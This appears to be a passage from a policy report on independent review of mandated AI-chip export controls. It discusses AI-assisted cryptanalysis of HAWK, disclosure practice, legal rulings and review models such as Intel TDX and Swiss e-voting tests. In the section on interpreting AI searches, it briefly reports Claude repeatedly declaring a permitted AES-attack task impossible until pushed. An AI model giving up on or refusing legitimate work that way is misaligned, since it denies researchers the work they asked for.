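Reviewers had already found a possible weakness in HAWK. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could recover the secret key much faster, which would halve the scheme's security in bits. They did not show how to find such a symmetry.

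Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model not released to the public, found a cryptographic attack in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), several copies of the model worked together with access to published research and mathematical software. The researcher who supervised them had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing charges.

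The Hacker News (2026) reported the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key:

| Version | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

For the practice target, which the designers provided for people to attack, this is an improvement by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. Anthropic's program was expected to recover such a key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a large server. The two versions meant for use remained far too hard to break, although the exponent fell by 28 and 37 per cent. The common statement that the attack halved HAWK's strength therefore describes the size of the lattice problem better than the estimated computation needed to solve it.

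Anthropic gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The next day the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition. They confirmed that the attack roughly halved the size of the main computation and said that simple repairs, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Ducas told Leiden University that the team had gone "one step too far" in pursuing efficiency.

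Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits from impressive results, but the scheme's designers had strong reason to dispute a false claim, and they accepted this one. The scheme had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Nobody had deployed it, so no customer needed a repair.

### How much the AI model added

Human reviewers had already done much of the work. Daniël van Gent thought that he and Pulles had been one modest step short of an attack, and Ducas said that three or four earlier attempts had come very close. In his view, the harder part is choosing the right direction, which researchers had already done in published work. A human reached similar results later the same week.

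Qtonic Quantum (2026), a newsletter from a company that sells security services, summarised a discussion on NIST's mailing list in which a researcher described a different, weaker attack on HAWK, produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The draft describing the attack was dated 17 July. If that account is right, two AI models from competing companies found weaknesses in HAWK by different methods within a few weeks of each other.

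Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, observed in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without any fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks too few people have studied even the older problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain, so he expects AI models to find many more.

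HAWK is therefore a success for open review, with an AI model as one of the reviewers. The model started from a public specification and used a public proof that showed what to look for. If HAWK had been a secret design, neither would have been available. But two years without a successful attack turned out to be weak evidence of security, because another 60 hours of thorough searching found one.

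### Checking an AI reviewer's findings

Anyone can confirm an attack that runs on a computer by running it, but other claims are much harder to check. In the same announcement as HAWK, Anthropic described an attack on a weakened form of AES, with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still far too slow to carry out. The model developed the idea in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

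AI models can also help with the checking. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, June 2026) described an algorithm that would recover HAWK's key in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. The work would then grow so slowly with key size that larger keys might not save the scheme. Markku-Juhani Saarinen of Tampere University spent two days building the algorithm with AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using perhaps a few hundred prompts.

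The algorithm guesses repeatedly until a guess succeeds, so its speed depends on how fast the number of guesses grows. Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) reported that 17 of 2,467 guesses succeeded at the smallest size tested, and none of 51 at twice that size. The second trial proved little, because the earlier rate would have produced fewer than one success in 51 guesses. Better evidence was that a quantity closely related to the number of guesses needed rose about 360-fold when the size doubled, whereas the claim implied roughly an eightfold rise. Cong Ling, one of the algorithm's inventors, later acknowledged that colleagues using AI had shown one of the assumptions to be invalid. Checking with AI had refuted a false claim against HAWK three weeks before Anthropic published a correct one.

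Machine-checked proofs are another option. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with computer-checked proofs of 132 main statements. The best-known result was a quantum attack related to the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An independent group of 21 cryptographers, some of whom had received the work two weeks before publication, assessed it and found no practical threat to the two standards, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still had to judge whether the formal statements matched the papers and what resources the attack would need at the key sizes in use.

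A government that commissions an AI-assisted review should budget for human checking as well as computing. Otherwise, a chipmaker could receive hundreds of plausible reports and be unable to tell which ones matter.

### How long and how hard a review must look

Cryptographers have long judged a design partly by how many years it has survived. Years were a rough measure of effort when skilled attention was scarce and the number of experts changed slowly, but they are a worse measure now that a company can buy a large amount of searching for flaws in a week. A legislator would learn more from a report of which models and tools the reviewers used, how much computing they paid for and which parts they examined than from the length of the review.

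Cheap searching also helps smugglers. In the earlier invented example, a copyable break that cost $20 million to find and $100 to use on each chip paid for itself after about 2,020 chips, if each brought in $10,000. If the search cost only $100,000, as HAWK's did, the break would pay for itself after

$100,000 ÷ ($10,000 − $100) ≈ 10.1,

or 11 chips. Finding a flaw in a chip may cost far more than finding one in a published scheme, so this is a warning rather than a forecast. But a review that searches less hard than a smuggling ring could afford to do says little about whether the ring would succeed.

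An AI search that finds no flaws is also hard to interpret, because the mechanism may be sound or the model may have stopped too early. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to improve attacks on AES, it at first kept answering that this was impossible, and they had to tell it several times to look for new ideas. One of the copies working on HAWK stopped pursuing the idea that eventually succeeded. Planting a few known flaws and counting how many the model finds would help to distinguish a sound mechanism from an incomplete search. Using several different models would also help, since copies of one model probably miss the same flaws. Saarinen found it extremely useful to have models from different companies check each other's work.

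A review soon goes out of date because AI models are getting better at finding flaws. Anthropic wrote in July that models had gone in a year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 of the full-strength ones. If the Commerce Department required a location check at the end of 2027, the check would have to withstand models that do not exist yet, and chips sold then would stay in use for years. Repeating the review whenever a much stronger model appeared would be more useful than one long review at the start, provided the maker could still update the mechanism.

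AI models may also narrow the gap between closed and open review. A chipmaker can run a model over a confidential design without showing the design to outsiders, so a closed review no longer has to be short of reviewers. The sponsor would still decide how hard to look and what to publish.

Independent reviewers may not have the best tools. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that both companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies endorsed repeated attempts to break such systems, but they restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Those safeguards could also obstruct a university group that wants to test a location check. Saarinen compared such limits with the US government's attempts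 to control cryptography in the 1990s, and wants powerful models that anyone can use.

### From ciphers to chips

The cases do not show that open review finds more flaws on average. People wrote about them because the flaws were serious or embarrassing, so the cases are not a random sample. Governments and companies rarely announce what closed reviews found. Also, some of the candidates that were broken quickly in NIST's competitions were weak designs that few organisations would have adopted anyway.

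The difference in timing is more informative. ROCA, EUCLEAK and the short key in TEA1 became public at least 5, 14 and 28 years, respectively, after the products or standards containing them appeared. By then, millions of devices depended on those products or standards. HAWK was public for more than three and a half years before it failed, not much less time than ROCA took to surface, but its designers could withdraw it in a day because NIST was still taking comments and had not adopted it. Early review was not enough by itself, since certification laboratories had also examined Infineon's chips before sale. The review also had to cover the right part and let people outside the process challenge the result.

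Open review is much easier for a cipher than for a chip. A cipher's specification is a document, and anyone with a computer can test it. An Nvidia H100 is expensive, and studying it physically requires a specialised laboratory. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to keep the layout secret. Even if it published the layout, outsiders would have to check that the factory had followed it. Another laboratory might need the same equipment and several more chips to confirm a finding.

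Outsiders can still learn a good deal from a finished product. The people who found ROCA did so by studying the keys that smart cards produced. Some parts of a location check are also easier to publish than the chip itself: the messages the chip and the landmark exchange, the rules for accepting a reply, and the software on the server and the customer's machine. Publishing these would expose no secret keys and would let anyone look for errors of the kind that weakened Clipper's escrow. Reviewers would need confidential access to examine the chip's layout and the factory's handling of keys, and the public could rely on their findings only if the maker could not stop them from reporting a failure.

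## Who is told of a flaw, and when

A reviewer who is free to report a failure still has to decide whom to tell first. Publishing immediately also informs smugglers, but a maker told in private may do nothing. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the reviewer tells the maker first and publishes later.

### How coordinated disclosure works

The process normally has four steps:

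1. The finder privately sends the maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If the maker does not respond, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and works out which products have it.
3. The maker develops and tests a repair while the finder stays silent until an agreed date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally allows 90 days.
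4. The maker releases the repair and the finder publishes, sometimes after a further wait so that customers can install it.

The agreed date gives the maker a reason to hurry. Mozilla, Dropbox and Tesla have promised to act on reports within a defined period. EFF considers those promises sincere and legally enforceable, but objects to companies deciding who may embarrass them.

Some flaws cannot be repaired. The finder and maker can then agree to delay publication so that customers have time to replace the product, add another safeguard or stop relying on it, as when the TETRA researchers waited 19 months. The finder may also publish a description of the flaw without working attack code. Nvidia could probably repair location software within a normal deadline, but if the flaw were in a licensing circuit, there would be no obvious date when it became safe to publish.

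### When the law requires the flawed mechanism

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a product's users want it repaired. When a mandated control has an enforcement failure, some of the users are the people the control is meant to stop. Smugglers, for example, could learn of a loophole from the maker's security notice.

The Commerce Department would also have an interest in when a flaw is disclosed. Officials might want to keep it quiet to hinder smugglers or to avoid admitting that they had required a faulty mechanism, and outsiders could not easily tell which. NIST said that the government had known about Clipper's weak checksum all along, but it said so only after the flaw was front-page news.

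Keeping a flaw secret can do harm even when the motive is good, because officials who approve exports on the basis of a location check need to know if it doesn't work, as do Congress and allied governments. They need to know which chips are affected and roughly what cheating costs, but most of them don't need to know the method. It is hard, though, to disclose a flaw without giving attackers any help in finding the method. Smugglers who learn only that a flaw exists know that a search is worthwhile, and a published proof of what to look for had helped the AI model that attacked HAWK.

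Owners can often protect themselves from a user-security failure before a repair exists, for instance by disconnecting chips from outside networks or moving sensitive work elsewhere. They need a warning more than owners of an ordinary product do, because the law might not let them remove the faulty feature.

If reports of flaws in a mandated feature went to the US government first, foreign customers could reasonably suspect that American agencies were using a flaw before anyone warned the chips' owners. The government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence use. The June text of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department require reports of tampering, but those reports would go to officials rather than customers.

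### How soon opponents would find the flaw

*No Security Through Obscurity*, a law review article by Moshirnia, traces the case for prompt publication to an 1853 reply to fears that writing about locks would encourage burglars. The reply was that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them", which, if true, means that keeping a flaw secret leaves only the potential victims unaware of it.

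Delaying publication makes sense only if opponents probably don't know about the flaw yet and won't find it before the repair is ready. Permanent secrecy works only if they don't find it for as long as the product is in use and everyone who knows about it keeps quiet.

A simple model shows how far apart these assumptions are. If opponents have the same chance *r* of finding the flaw each month, then

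chance that they find it within *m* months = 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ.

| Chance each month | Found during a six-month repair | Found during five years of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 11% |
| 2% | 11% | 70% |
| 30% | 88% | Almost certain |

The monthly rates are invented. At 2 per cent, waiting six months for a repair looks sensible, but a plan to keep the flaw secret for five years would probably fail. At 30 per cent, even the six-month wait would usually protect nobody.

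Nobody knows how often different people independently find the same flaw in an AI chip, and the rate is hard to measure because smugglers do not announce the flaws they find. Past cases vary. The flaw behind EUCLEAK stayed out of public view for 14 years, while two researchers independently found the weakness in HDCP at about the same time.

AI models probably raise the rate at which different people find the same flaw, since smugglers can use them too. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses in internet cryptography, but did not say whether the weaknesses were the same.

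If the maker can repair an enforcement failure, a short delay before publishing it seems right, provided that export officials are told at once. Honest owners lose little by not knowing how to exploit it. Permanent secrecy is much harder to defend, because it relies on smugglers failing for years to find a flaw that someone else has already found.

### The Dutch ruling on MIFARE Classic

If the person who finds a flaw and the maker of the product cannot agree on when to disclose it, the maker may ask a court to set the date. The Dutch chipmaker NXP did this in 2008 over its MIFARE Classic chip. Many countries used the chip in transport cards and building passes, and the new Dutch national transport card also contained it.

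Researchers under Bart Jacobs at Radboud University showed in March 2008 that the NXP chip had serious weaknesses. The university says it immediately told NXP and the Dutch government in confidence (Radboud University Nijmegen, 2008). The researchers then withheld the details and in June sent NXP the paper they planned to publish in October. The university also offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP declined, according to the Dutch magazine Computable.

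NXP wanted time to add security measures before criminals could clone cards on a large scale, its director Fred Rausch said in DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) reported the researchers' reply that NXP had already had plenty of time, since clones of the chip had existed since 2004. Earlier studies had also broken most of the chip's security, according to Princeton CITP's *Transit Card Maker Sues Dutch University to Block Paper*. NXP's case for delay therefore depended on criminals not knowing things that were already partly public.

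The court in Arnhem refused the injunction on 18 July. EDRi, a European digital-rights group, reports the court's reasons in *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. The court found that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits restrictions only for a convincingly shown, pressing social need. It also found that the university had acted with due care and that publication would help people guard against the weaknesses. Any damage, it held, would come from NXP's production of a deficient chip, for which NXP was responsible, and not from the paper.

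NXP said some customers would need months to change their systems and others years. Publication was planned for about seven months after the first warning, so the court accepted that the paper would appear while some customers were still exposed.

### The English injunction on car immobilisers

The English High Court reached the opposite result on 25 June 2013. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and a colleague had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip used in car keys. The car's immobiliser stops it from starting unless the right chip is present. Their paper would have disclosed the chip's secret algorithm.

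Volkswagen argued that publication would help thieves steal millions of its cars. Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, as York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* recounts. He acknowledged the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", according to Communications of the ACM. Verdult still spoke at the conference that August, but the injunction barred him from discussing the algorithm's flaw.

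The length of notice doesn't explain why the two courts differed. In the Volkswagen case, the researchers had told the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before the conference, according to a passage from their paper that the Dutch law firm SOLV quoted. Volkswagen based its claim on confidential information. The researchers had worked out the algorithm from a key-programming tool sold online, and the judge thought the tool's makers had probably obtained it improperly. In the MIFARE case, Radboud's researchers had studied the system itself. A reviewer of an AI chip would therefore be safer working from a purchased chip than from leaked documents, even if both revealed the same flaw.

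The immobiliser paper came out in August 2015, two years late. It reported that measures now existed against two of the attacks where the chip had been badly configured, but The Next Web (2015) complained that the injunction had left the problem unfixed. Changing newly made keys does little for cars already on the road, so the delay could not have protected all of Volkswagen's customers.

Both rulings were preliminary, and neither binds an American court. US judges are very reluctant to stop publication in advance, because the Constitution protects free speech. But a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement to see a chip's layout may give up much of that protection.

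### Whether US law protects the tester

A researcher can get into legal trouble before having anything to publish. The DMCA, which was used to threaten the SDMI researchers, also restricts bypassing the protection on firmware. The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions, and in October 2024 renewed the one for good-faith security research.

The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. The researcher's sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and the work must take place in a setting designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or the people who use it.

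Someone who bought an AI chip and looked for a user-security failure should meet these conditions fairly easily. An enforcement failure is a harder case, since a loophole in a location check does not endanger the chip or its owner. The researcher could argue that a security mechanism is defective if people can fool it, and that reporting the defect helps to repair it. That reading is reasonable, but the wording is ambiguous. A researcher who rented a chip would need permission from the cloud company, which might refuse.

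The exemption has other limits:

- It covers the act of bypassing a measure, but not the DMCA's separate ban on distributing tools for doing so. Publishing a working program is therefore riskier than publishing a paper.
- It expires in October 2027, about two months before Commerce's deadline for requiring a mechanism if the Chip Security Act becomes law at the end of December 2026. The Librarian may well renew it again, but a long test could start under one set of rules and finish under another.
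- It is no defence under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

Researchers who test their own chip are unlikely to break the federal hacking law. However, a realistic test of a location check has to include forged replies, and sending those to somebody else's landmark server might break it. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that law, but the policy does not stop a company from suing.

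US and British hacking laws often don't clearly distinguish criminals from good-faith researchers, as Lawfare explains. Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas interviewed researchers about these risks for a 2026 study. Broad hacking laws discourage legitimate work, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary on the disclose.io blog. The study names disclose.io as part of the remedy. Written permission from Commerce, the chipmaker and the server's operator would remove much of the doubt for an official review, but it would not help an uninvited outsider.

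### What Europe requires makers to report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on makers rather than protecting testers. Since 11 September 2026, makers of most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a repair or other remedy is available. They must also inform affected users.

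These duties should apply to an AI chip sold in Europe, but they would not cover every failure of a mandated control. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system "without permission of the system owner". If intruders broke into a data centre's systems through the location software, the chipmaker would have to report it. But a smuggler who fooled the location check on its own chips would have the owner's permission, so on a plain reading the duty would not apply.

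A flaw that only a good-faith tester had discovered would not trigger the duty either, though the tester or maker could report it voluntarily. The Act doesn't give testers permission to test an AI chip or a right to publish what they find. It does make it harder for a US sponsor to keep a chipmaker quiet, because a chipmaker that didn't report attacks on European customers at the US government's request could be breaking EU law.

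### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography

On 2 December 2026, US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The officials said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

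The public thus learned of the problem and the remedy, but not the method. Some companies knew more. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet firm Cloudflare, who wrote that he had been briefed but couldn't yet give all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older kinds of public-key cryptography.

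Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the existing standards have to be replaced. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

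The statement announced no pause in research. But VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. He could not establish whether all of them had complied. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request.

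The same sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right to see significant code-breaking findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or how widely they would apply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's right to decide who sees such work and when.

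Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and accepted that some discoveries need careful disclosure while people prepare defences (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposed "slowing down scientific discovery itself", because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the joint statement also endorsed her argument.

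Her position depends on laboratories being able to protect what they find. Once a laboratory makes a discovery, a spy can steal it, so officials who distrust the companies' security have some reason to slow the research as well as the publication. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also hold for code-breaking, the pause has used up most of the lead it was meant to protect.

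The dispute directly affects location checks. The identity key in Nvidia's H100 is an elliptic-curve key, and a different kind of key would be hard to add after the chip is sold. No one has said publicly that the new weaknesses would let an attacker forge the chip's signature. But Commerce would need to know whether they would before relying on those signatures, and an independent reviewer might not be able to find out under the present secrecy.

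The proposed NSA rules could also limit who may carry out a review. One of Reuters' sources warned that non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. A reviewer who had to show work to the NSA first and wait for permission to publish would not be as independent as a mandate requires. Rules confined to attacks on widely used ciphers would do less harm, because a reviewer could still test the chip's firmware, the timing limits and the server's criteria for accepting replies.

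## What a review before a mandate would consist of

No government has put a mandated chip control through a complete independent review, so there is no single model to copy. Most parts of the review described here come from researchers' proposals or from what Switzerland, Intel and DARPA, the US military's research agency, have tried. The rest are inferences from how earlier reviews, such as Clipper's, fell short.

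| Step | Who does it | What keeps them independent | Failure it guards against | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Published threat model and requirement** | NIST drafts, the public comments, Commerce issues | The chipmaker can comment but has no veto | Nobody can test the mechanism because nobody has defined failure | Proposal: *Keys Under Doormats* |
| **2. Working prototype** | The chipmaker | Other people test it | Officials approve a design that exists only on paper | Proposal: *Keys Under Doormats* |
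| **3. Expert review with full access to the design** | Specialists whom an outside body chooses | Public money and a right to publish the verdict | Secrecy hides deep flaws | Practice: Google and Intel |
| **4. Paid red team with real hardware** | Two security laboratories | A fixed fee, whatever they find | The product differs from its documents | Proposal: Baker and colleagues; partly practice: DARPA |
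| **5. Open test with legal protection** | Anyone who registers | A written promise not to sue, and no duty of silence | Invited experts overlook the same things | Practice: Switzerland; the promise is an inference from SDMI |
| **6. Public report with any dissent** | The reviewers | A publication date in the contract | A verdict on one part passes for a verdict on the whole | Inference from Clipper |
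| **7. Decision against fixed criteria** | The Commerce Secretary | Criteria that predate the results | Officials move the pass mark | Inference |
| **8. Limited pilot** | Volunteer data centres and outside monitors | The monitors publish the error rates | Some faults appear only in ordinary use | Proposal: Baker and colleagues |
| **9. Continued testing, with power to suspend** | NIST commissions tests, Commerce suspends | A budget for several years | New attacks appear and the product changes | Practice: Switzerland |

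The large role for NIST is also an inference. NIST tested Copycode as the National Bureau of Standards, it runs public cipher competitions, and Baker and colleagues list a NIST contest as one way to have these mechanisms attacked. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which would write the chip rule and might not welcome news that the rule doesn't work. An outside body such as the National Academies could choose the reviewers, and Commerce could commit the money before anyone knew the results.

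### What the mechanism must withstand

A threat model describes the opponents that a mechanism must withstand, including their money, skills and access. For a location check, it would have to specify whether opponents can open the server, keep the chip for years, control the network around it or bribe someone at the factory. The requirement then sets out what the check must achieve against those opponents.

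Huizenga's text mentions threat models only among the research activities that the Secretary might support during the assessment due two years after enactment. It refers to "updating and clarifying" them, although nothing earlier in the text requires anyone to write one.

The pass mark belongs in the same document. For a ping-based check, with invented numbers, the mechanism might fail if:

- the cheapest attack that reviewers find would cost a smuggler less than $10,000 a chip across 10,000 chips;
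- any attack gives an outsider a customer's data or the power to stop a chip;
- more than one honest chip in 100 cannot pass within a week.

In the earlier invented example, a check vulnerable to the copyable break would fail the review, because that break cost $2,100 a chip at that scale. A check that only the laboratory's method could beat would pass, because that method cost $15,100 a chip.

A chipmaker has reason to push for a narrow threat model that its product already satisfies, and an opponent of the mandate has reason to push for one so broad that no product could satisfy it. Publishing a draft of the threat model for comment lets each side expose the other's distortions.

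### Letting experts see the design

Reviewers of a location check can already examine the Fleet Intelligence tool, which Nvidia offers as an open-source project, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). They would still need the maker's cooperation to examine the chip's firmware and how the factory handles keys.

Intel has cooperated with Google in that way twice. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is a confidential-computing feature that keeps a cloud customer's data secret even from the company running the machine. That company is therefore a potential attacker, much as the owner of an exported AI chip would be.

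Before Intel released TDX, it gave a Google team the design documents and the source code of the main software. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes the nine-month review, which examined 81 potential attack routes, confirmed ten security flaws and prompted five further changes to strengthen the defences. The worst flaw let untrusted code run with TDX's special privileges, which would have exposed every customer's protected machine. Intel fixed the flaws in the code before the product went on sale, then published most of the source code so that others could continue the work.

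The team also listed what it could not examine. Intel withheld the source code of MCHECK, the component that verifies the machine's settings at start-up, which everything else depends on. The team had no microcode (the lowest-level instructions inside a processor), hardware designs or test machines, so it left attacks using malicious hardware out of scope. Aktas and colleagues conceded that "some aspects of the review are based on trust".

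Google reviewed TDX again for five months in 2025, this time with a machine to experiment on and AI tools to help search the code. Intel had added 34,862 lines to the TDX software since the version Google first reviewed. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that let a cloud operator take over a customer's protected machine completely, and four that leaked confidential memory from the TDX software itself. Customers were already using the affected version. Intel has since repaired all five flaws, and Google found no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

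Microsoft had also reviewed that version with Intel, and Intel's report on the joint work lists six vulnerabilities. Google's later review still found new ones, which is a good reason to appoint more than one group of reviewers.

MCHECK remained closed to the 2025 team, and some kinds of information leak stayed out of scope. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* covers an area that the 2023 review had left out. It describes an attack in which someone with physical access places a device between a server's processor and its memory. SC Media reported that the researchers used cheap equipment to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing systems, and that stolen attestation keys could undermine Nvidia's equivalent. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

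A cloud provider that guards its data centers may reasonably set physical attacks aside, but a reviewer of an exported chip has to consider them because the chip's owner controls physical access to it. A location check that relied on confidential computing could pass a review on Google's 2023 terms and still fail against a smuggler who attacked the chip with workbench tools.

Google's independence also had a commercial basis, because it planned to offer TDX to its cloud customers and so had good reason to look hard for anything that endangered their data. No cloud company has a similar reason to spend nine months finding out whether smugglers can fool the US government. Private reviewers may well look for user-security failures at their own expense, but the government will probably have to pay people to look for enforcement failures.

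### Attacking real hardware

Documents and source code describe what a product should do, so a red team also has to attack the finished product.

DARPA ran one of the largest public exercises of this kind on security hardware. From July to October 2020, it invited researchers to attack experimental processors designed to stop software from exploiting common hardware flaws. It organised the exercise with the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service and Synack, a security company that supplied researchers it had already vetted (DARPA, 2020). Anyone who found a valid flaw received a cash reward.

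According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 people spent over 13,000 hours on the bug bounty, or about 22 hours each. They tested more than 980 processors and found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high in severity, as MeriTalk reported. The design teams deployed and verified three fixes during the exercise. DARPA then took another three months to check everyone's work.

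DARPA was judging its own project, and it counted this as a success. The processors had not resisted every attack, but IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* explains that the agency based its verdict on the proven value of the designs and on learning where they needed strengthening. That is a fair way to judge a research programme, but a mandate needs a stricter standard, because a single critical flaw might defeat it if smugglers can copy the attack.

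DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty* invited participants to attack the software running on the processors, so it did not measure resistance to physical attacks with a microscope and a probe. But DARPA released its testing platform and tools in 2021, which let others repeat or extend the work.

A red team for a location check would need chips it could ruin, and it should buy them anonymously from dealers so that the maker cannot supply specially prepared ones. It would also need freedom to attack the whole system, because the weak point might be the server's rule for accepting a late reply, or the clerk who records a chip's new address after a repair. Two laboratories working separately, each paid a fixed fee plus a bonus for every confirmed flaw, would be better than one, so that neither could please the sponsor by finding nothing.

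Baker and colleagues suggest companies and intelligence agencies as possible red teams, in addition to a NIST contest. An intelligence agency knows better than anyone what a hostile state could do to a chip. But it publishes little and may prefer to keep a flaw for its own use, so its work should supplement, not replace, that of a public red team.

### Opening the test to anyone

Switzerland's experience with electronic voting is the best evidence for opening both the product and its code to outsiders. By early 2019, 15 cantons had offered online voting in more than 300 trials, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*. Swiss Post, the national postal service, had developed a new system with "complete verifiability", which means voters and officials should be able to detect any manipulation of the votes.

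Federal law required Swiss Post to have this system certified and to disclose its source code before first use. The national and cantonal governments also decided that such systems must undergo a public intrusion test, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*. Swiss Post published the certified code on 7 February 2019 and opened a mock federal vote to attackers from 25 February to 24 March. The security firm SCRT supervised the test, and rewards ranged from 100 francs for a minor improvement to 50,000 for manipulating votes undetected, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*.

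The results alone made the system look ready. About 3,200 people took part, and none of them broke in. Swiss Post received 173 findings, and it and the authorities confirmed 16 of them, all in the lowest category.

Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019) acknowledged on 12 March that outside experts reading the source code had found a critical gap through which someone could manipulate votes without leaving proof. The error did not by itself let anyone into the system, which helps explain how an intrusion test could go so well while the system's main safeguard was broken. The Federal Chancellery declared that the system did not meet the legal requirements. Expatica reported that Swiss Post also admitted the error had come to light in 2017, which means the certified code had contained a known error.

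A further flaw affected the older system that some cantons were already using, and those cantons could not use it for the vote on 19 May. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*, the Chancellery announced a review of its certification and authorisation procedures, commissioned outside experts and published their three final reports.

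The Chancellery itself commissioned examinations of the rebuilt system. Swissinfo reported that an early series found flaws in the cryptographic protocol and shortcomings in the security documents. SCRT's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (2022) rated all its findings moderate. The Chancellery also paid SCRT to audit the voting website, and SCRT's *E-voting web application* reports one low-risk issue. The regulator now chose and paid the auditor, and other people could check the auditor's work because the code was public.

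Swiss Post has also repeated the public attack. In June and July 2024 it opened an exact copy of its live system to attack for 17 days, according to its *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024). Swissinfo's *Hackers find only minor issues with Swiss Post’s e-voting system* described 7,000 hackers, but that figure comes from 6,923 internet addresses and does not show how many skilled people spent serious time on the test. Swiss Post received four reports and confirmed one, which was of low severity. It paid 4,500 francs, although it had offered up to 250,000 for undetected manipulation of the ballot. The small payout could mean the system is sound or few experts tried very hard.

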